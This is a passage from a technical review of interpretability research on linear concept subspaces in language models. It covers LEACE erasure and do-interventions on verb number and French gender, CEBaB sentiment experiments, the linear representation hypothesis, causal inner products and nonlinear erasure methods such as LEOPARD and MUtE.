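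Accuracy under the do-intervention almost matched the original accuracy in both GPT-2 large and Llama 2. Guerner and colleagues sometimes set the concept to the value that already fits the text, so the model can be right in those cases even if the intervention does nothing. But those cases alone cannot explain the result. Suppose 70% of the test texts need a singular verb and the model always chooses the correct verb form. If the intervention had no effect, accuracy would be 70% when they set the concept to singular and 30% when they set it to plural, or 50% on average.

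At first sight it is odd that a subspace with half the information can give almost full control. The two tests measure different things, however. Mutual information depends on how certain the number is, while a forced choice depends only on which form is ahead. Suppose singular and plural are equally common, the full representation always settles the number, and the concept component alone makes the intended number 90% likely. The component then carries

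1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

out of one bit, close to the encapsulation scores for number. If it made the intended number 90% likely in every text, it would still win every forced choice. Guerner and colleagues conclude that control does not require the true causal direction, as long as the concept component holds a significant share of the information.

The forced choice is also a lenient test of control. It compares only two forms of one word, so an intervention passes if it makes "walk" more probable than "walks", even when both are very improbable and an unrelated word is the most probable. The stability score partly guards against this because it measures how much the complement still determines about the next word, but it is an average over many texts.

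### Why gender failed

For French gender, erasure did not significantly reduce accuracy, and the do-intervention did worse than erasure. Both results follow if much of the gender information remains in the complement. The model could then still use that information to choose the right form after erasure, and the information would conflict with the new concept component when an intervention sets the opposite gender.

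Guerner and colleagues attribute the weaker result on French gender to the French model, which has fewer parameters than the English ones and was trained on less text. In preliminary experiments, smaller English GPT-2 models also did notably worse on number than GPT-2 large. This makes their explanation plausible, but the gender experiment differs from the number experiments in language, concept and model. Testing a larger model on French gender, or the small French model on French verbal number, would help separate these factors.

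At least two other explanations fit the scores. LEACE chooses its direction from correlations in the training text, so it may have picked up features that merely accompany gender, a failure Kumar and colleagues described. The encoding may also not be linear in the required sense. Each pair of adjectives has its own difference between output vectors, and if the difference for "actif" and "active" points in a different direction from the one for "ancien" and "ancienne", no single direction will work for both. A subspace of several dimensions might then work.

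Searching directly for the subspace with the best counterfactual scores could have addressed the problem of correlations, but the computation is intractable. It contains nested sums over an infinite set of representations. Even with samples of 1,000 concept components and 1,000 complements, one evaluation covers a million combinations, and a search would have to repeat this for every candidate subspace. Guerner and colleagues leave a workable approximation to future work, so their scores describe the direction that LEACE found, and a better one may exist. They call it a "tantalizing prospect" that a counterfactual objective could find one dimension with all the information about a concept, but they have no example of such a dimension in a real model.

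### Predicting the effect of edited reviews

CEBaB also provides a test with an external standard. It pairs reviews with versions that people edited to change only one aspect, for example from good food to bad food. Running a sentiment classifier on both versions shows how much the edit changes its prediction. The benchmark compares this measured effect with the effect that an explanation method estimates from the classifier's representations.

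Guerner and colleagues tested classifiers built on BERT, on RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and on GPT-2, which rated the overall sentiment of a review in two, three or five classes. They compared INLP and LEACE with versions that use the same projections for a do-intervention. One of the benchmark's losses, the cosine loss, measures only whether the estimated and real effects point in the same direction. It is 0 for the same direction and 1 for directions at right angles. With five classes, the cosine losses were:

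| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| INLP with do-intervention | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| LEACE | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LEACE with do-intervention | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Best other method in CEBaB | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The do-intervention helped LEACE most. This makes sense, because erasure only removes the old value, whereas the human edits replace it with a new one. On BERT and RoBERTa, both do-interventions also had a lower loss than the best other method.

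On GPT-2 they had almost no effect on the direction, and the estimates remained nearly unrelated to the real effects. The method that gave precise control over number in GPT-2 large did not carry over to a GPT-2 sentiment classifier. The two experiments differ in concept, task and model size, so we can't tell from them which difference is responsible. But the best other method reached 0.59 on the same classifier, so the effects are at least partly predictable.

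The other two losses account for the size of the effect. One measures the distance between the estimated and real effects, and the other compares only their magnitudes. According to the paper's summary, the do-intervention improves direction but not magnitude for LEACE, and magnitude but not direction for INLP. The published numbers don't fully match this summary. INLP's cosine loss fell in all nine combinations of model and number of classes, though often by only 0.01 or 0.02. For LEACE, the loss on magnitude alone fell in five of the nine, including a drop from 0.71 to 0.61 on BERT with five classes. Across all three losses, at least one of the do-interventions beat the best other method in six of 27 comparisons.

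### Versions of the paper

The results changed considerably between versions. Guerner and colleagues found their subspaces with R-LACE in 2023 and switched to LEACE in February 2024. This may be why their description of LEACE fits R-LACE better. The 2025 version added Llama 2, the CEBaB experiments and words of more than one token.

The definition of the erasure score also changed. In 2024 the "erasure ratio" was the share of concept information left in the complement, so lower was better. In 2025 it became the share removed, so higher is better, and a score of 0.78 corresponds to 0.22 on the earlier scale. The paper appears to have remained a preprint, and Svete's website lists it as a 2023 preprint.

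## The linear representation hypothesis and later evidence

The linear representation hypothesis is broader than the linear subspace hypothesis. It claims that models represent concepts as directions or linear subspaces, and much of the work on it concerns control, whereas the linear subspace hypothesis is a claim about information. In GPT-2 large and Llama 2, a single direction gave almost full control over verb number but contained only about half of the information about it.

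Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three meanings of the claim:

- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can predict the value of the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the representation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

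They connected the three with a formal account of the output layer, in which γ(y) is the output vector of the word y. They defined a concept by its counterfactual pairs, the pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The concept has a direction γ_C if every pair satisfies γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = αγ_C, where α is positive and may differ from pair to pair. Measurement follows because the log-odds of y₁ over y₀ are the inner product of h with this difference, which equals α h·γ_C.

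Unlike a trained probe, γ_C does not pick up correlations in the text. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to rely on gender, but the differences between English words and their French translations would not change.

Intervening on a concept C requires a second vector, the steering vector λ_C. It has a positive inner product with γ_C and a zero inner product with the direction of every concept that is causally separable from C. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". When C is gender, adding λ_C to h therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". As in LEACE, the vector used to read a concept generally differs from the vector used to change it.

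Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The 26 concepts that did align included the contrast between a verb's base form and its third-person singular, which Guerner and colleagues used for grammatical number. When the prompt was "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

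The account covers only the output layer, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that it requires two-valued concepts that can be expressed by pairs of single-token words. Truthfulness has no such pairs, and the words in one pair can differ in several concepts at once. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

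### Which hypothesis claims more

The linear subspace hypothesis is a stronger claim about information than the linear representation hypothesis, because a direction can steer a concept even if other directions also carry information about it. Suppose the difference between plural and singular output vectors is (1, 0.5) for one verb and (1, −0.5) for another. Adding (1, 0) to h shifts both verbs toward the plural by the same amount, but the second coordinate of h still affects whether the singular or plural form of each verb is favored.

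The strict subspace condition rules this case out because the two differences are not parallel. If all the differences are parallel and equally long, the probability of a plural depends on h only through h·γ_C, whichever verb is likely. The line along γ_C then satisfies encapsulation and counterfactual erasure exactly. Parallel differences of unequal length are not enough, because the rest of h affects the certainty about number by making one verb or the other more likely. For example, when h·γ_C = 1, a verb with α = 1 is plural with probability 0.73 and a verb with α = 3 with probability 0.95.

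In other respects, the linear subspace hypothesis is a weaker claim. It applies to any layer and allows subspaces of several dimensions, with points arranged in any way inside them. If one value of a concept filled a disc in a plane and the other formed a ring around it, the plane would contain all the information, but no single direction would separate the two values.

### The choice of inner product

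The output layer uses h only through its inner products with the output vectors. If we replace h by Bh and each output vector γ by (B⁻¹)ᵀγ, where B is any invertible matrix, every word keeps its probability. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so Park and colleagues argue that it does not favor one set of coordinates over another. But the replacement can change which vectors are perpendicular, and therefore the orthogonal complement of a concept subspace.

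The four representations from the LEACE example show how much this can matter. The matrix B here subtracts the first coordinate from the second:

| Number | h | Bh |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Plural | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Singular | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Singular | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) |

Suppose the model writes a plural verb whenever h₂ is greater than h₁. In the new coordinates, this happens whenever the second coordinate is positive. The difference between the class means is vertical in both coordinate systems, so we take the vertical axis as the concept subspace. This subspace is perfect in the new coordinates because the verb's number depends only on the second coordinate.

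In the old coordinates, the counterfactual distribution combines h₁ from one text with h₂ from another. A value of 2 for h₂ always gives a plural and −2 always gives a singular, but when h₂ is 0, which happens half the time, h₁ decides. The probability of a plural is therefore 1/4 if h₁ = 1 and 3/4 if h₁ = −1, and the complement carries

1 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 = 0.19 bits.

The concept component carries 0.5 bits, and the full representation carries one. As ratios, the scores are:

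| | Counterfactual erasure | Encapsulation |
|---|---|---|
| Old coordinates | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| New coordinates | 1 | 1 |

The scores for number in GPT-2 large were 0.78 and 0.52. Their resemblance to the first row may be a coincidence, but it shows that a model could encode number perfectly along one dimension and still get such scores. This explanation works only if Guerner and colleagues used an orthogonal projection, because LEACE's own oblique projection adjusts to the change of coordinates and gives perfect scores in both rows.

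Park and colleagues' solution is a causal inner product, defined as one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. It also turns the reading vector γ_C into the steering vector λ_C. To estimate it, they assume that when we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its values on separable concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The matching inner product for representations is hᵀ Cov(γ) h′, so two representation vectors are orthogonal when the scores they give to words are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. In the four-point example, if the vocabulary consists of two verbs in both forms, with output vectors (±1, ±1) in the new coordinates, this inner product gives the same split as LEACE.

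The causal inner product is not unique, because the orthogonality condition leaves d free parameters. Park and colleagues chose the simplest setting and found that most separable concepts in Llama 2 were nearly orthogonal under it. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality is weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning.

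*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If the scores of Guerner and colleagues come from an orthogonal projection, they treat h and Bh as different even though the model's predictions are identical.

### Whether erasers find the direction the model uses

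Even with a suitable inner product, the quality of the subspace depends on the method used to find it. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that INLP makes random changes to representations while removing the target information, and that Mean Projection and LEACE are more targeted. This supports Guerner and colleagues' choice of LEACE, but a targeted edit may still miss some of the information the model uses.

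Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property (completeness) and how little it changes others (selectivity). They defined reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores. They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the target is the grammatical number of the subject and the other property is the number of the nearer noun, "keys". They used separately trained probes to measure both properties before and after the intervention. For every method, greater completeness came with lower selectivity, and non-linear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones.

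The non-linear methods adjust a representation until a small neural network assigns it the desired value, so they might change only the outputs of probes. However, the more complete and reliable methods also had a greater effect on BERT's predictions. In the 2024 version of the paper, Canby and colleagues reported that linear methods were more reliable in later layers, and that setting a new value was far more reliable than removing the old one. Both earlier findings would favor the do-intervention on the last hidden state, although Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.

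A direction can also predict a concept without having any effect on the model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from Llama 2's representations of their names at layer 8. To test a probe's direction, they replaced one person's component along it with another's and let the model complete "[name] was born in 19". If the model uses the direction, the predicted decade should move to that of the second person. They compared an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge probe (which penalizes large weights) and a direction trained on the outcomes of such swaps:

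| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap | Angle to the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Making no change also gives an error of 13.7. The probe that predicted the birth year best therefore had no useful effect on the model's answer, while the other two directions roughly halved the error.

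The cause is the way regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the data, the weight is

w = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and a real covariance of 1, and another has variance 0.01 and an accidental covariance of 0.005. Least squares gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.5, so the accidental one dominates. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.05.

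Testing on new data does not always reveal the problem. It did in Llama 2, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people not in its training data. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial process, the least-squares probe predicted new cases better than the ridge probe did, even though steering with the least-squares probe had almost no effect.

This failure applies only partly to LEACE. For a concept coded 0 or 1, the least-squares weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means. LEACE uses Σ⁻¹δ to measure the concept, but it moves the representation along δ, the direction ridge regression approaches as the penalty grows. Replacing a singular text's LEACE component with a plural one therefore moves h by δ on average, whereas a swap along the least-squares direction barely moves it, because the representations hardly vary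 in that direction. With limited data, Σ⁻¹δ can still make the size of each step unreliable. δ is also not guaranteed to be the best direction, since steering in Llama 2 became worse again when the ridge penalty was too large.

Emneby and colleagues did not test LEACE, and they studied continuous quantities rather than two-valued concepts. For verb number, the do-intervention succeeded, which is direct evidence that LEACE found a direction the output layer uses.

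### How many dimensions hold a concept

Removing one dimension with LEACE stops only linear classifiers. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looked for orthogonal projections that also stop non-linear classifiers. Their method, LEOPARD, makes the whole distribution of the projected vectors the same for every value of the concept, whereas LEACE makes only the means the same. In the stronger version, they first apply an orthogonalized form of LEACE and then match the distributions in the remaining space. These are some of the results, with the accuracy of a neural network trained to recover the concept:

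| Concept and representations | Dimensions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, GloVe word vectors | 175 of 300 | 100% | 51.8% | 50% |
| Gender, BERT biographies | 618 of 768 | 99.4% | 55.9% | 53.5% |
| Dialect, vectors for tweets | 285 of 300 | 88.0% | 57.2% | 50% |

The linear subspace hypothesis is trivially true if the subspace can be the whole space, and a subspace of 618 out of 768 dimensions is close to that. The projection also removed much other information, as accuracy at predicting a person's profession from the biographies fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

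Gender itself may occupy fewer than 618 dimensions, because the method finds a subspace whose removal is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest one. More importantly, the method removes correlational information. Profession and gender are correlated in the biographies, so an eraser that leaves profession intact also leaves some information about gender. Under a counterfactual measure, this remaining information would not count against the subspace, provided that the model does not use profession to determine gender.

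Non-linear erasure can preserve more of the other information in a representation than removing a flat subspace does. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained an encoder to produce a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original representation from the code and the concept's value. On the BERT biographies, a classifier recovered gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, while accuracy on profession was still about 74%. LEOPARD retained less at a similar level of erasure, which suggests that removing a flat subspace discards more non-gender information than necessary.

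The gap between linear and non-linear methods is smaller for control. Simai and colleagues also edited the last hidden state of Llama 2, where Guerner and colleagues had intervened, to change the gender of the person in a biography. Their non-linear method made words of the target gender more likely than words of the original gender in 99.2% of cases, compared with 92.6% for adding a fixed vector. But the non-linear edit lowered accuracy on profession from 56.2% to 49.5%, while the fixed vector left it unchanged.

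### Changing one concept at a time

Guerner and colleagues assume in their causal account that the concept does not affect h⊥ and that the two components are independent after an intervention. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a related property in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used artificial sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a long list of features, most of them zero. By correlational measures, most features were specific to one concept.

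Mueller and colleagues then set the best feature for each concept value to five times its usual maximum and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on the values of all other concepts. The mean score was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. However, the sum includes many values. For tense it includes nine, so a score of 0.25 would mean that the average side effect was 44% as large as the effect on tense.

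When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the features hardly interacted. Two features can therefore act independently of each other while each still changes several concepts, which is why a concept subspace needs tests such as containment and stability. The experiment used autoencoder features and unusually strong edits, so it does not measure how selective LEACE's directions are.

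Simai and colleagues examined what happens when the concept and the other content are correlated. Their theory assumes that these are independent, so they built artificial data in which they could vary the dependence from none to complete. One of three content coordinates became increasingly predictive of a four-valued concept, while the other two stayed independent of it. Because they had generated the data, they knew the correct result of changing the concept and could measure the error:

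| Strength of dependence | Error after steering | Error with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.533 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 |

Erasure stayed at chance throughout, but information about the correlated coordinate was gradually lost. A method that assumes independence can therefore still work under moderate correlation. But the artificial process defines a correct answer for every combination of concept and content, even those that never occur together. A language model may have no sensible response to such a combination. The experiment also does not measure how strongly number or gender correlates with other content in real representations.

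### Erasure and counterfactuals from one mapping

Guerner and colleagues use one projection for two purposes: Ph is the erased representation, and adding a new concept component to it gives the counterfactual one. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, derives both from a mapping that need not be a projection. For each concept value i, an invertible function fᵢ transforms the representations with that value into a common distribution. The erased representation is fᵢ(h), and the counterfactual one with value j is

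h′ = fⱼ⁻¹(fᵢ(h)).

A representation and its counterfactuals therefore have the same erased form. If h∥ is constant for each concept value and h⊥ is independent of the concept, one valid way to erase the concept is to subtract each class's mean concept component. The counterfactual is then h⊥ plus the other class's component, exactly as in the do-intervention.

The methods differ when the concept component varies within each class. Suppose its coordinate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in singular texts and between 3 and 5 in plural ones. For a singular text at 0.25, the do-intervention draws coordinates from plural texts and averages the model's predictions over them. MUtE instead assigns the text one counterpart, such as 3.5, which is equally far along the plural range. A mapping that reversed the order and chose 4.5 would match the distributions just as well, but Saillenfest's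 algorithm favors mappings close to a shift by the difference between the class centers.

In theory, MUtE's counterfactuals follow the real distribution of the target class, which avoids the unnatural combinations that independent recombination can create. However, choosing fᵢ requires the concept's current value. Saillenfest assumes a perfect classifier in the theory but uses a trained one in practice, and misclassified examples move in roughly the wrong direction. The do-intervention replaces h∥ without requiring the concept's old value.

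Saillenfest tested the counterfactuals by changing gender in the vectors of 628 short biographies and converting the results back into text. The table gives the share of gendered words that matched the target, and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a correctly edited biography:

| Method | Gendered words that match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the correctly edited text | 98% | 79 |
| Shift by the mean difference | 46% | 61 |
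| Linear optimal transport | 65% | 60 |
| MUtE | 85% | 33 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31 |

Saillenfest says the two simpler linear methods have higher overlap because they change too little. But the vector of the correctly edited text has both the best match and the highest overlap, so changing the gender completely does not require so many other changes. In one example, MUtE correctly changed "he" to "she" but also moved a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. The linear approximation, which uses a separate linear map for each direction of the change, matched the target gender more often than MUtE, so the non-linear part of the mapping was not necessary for controlling gender in this test.
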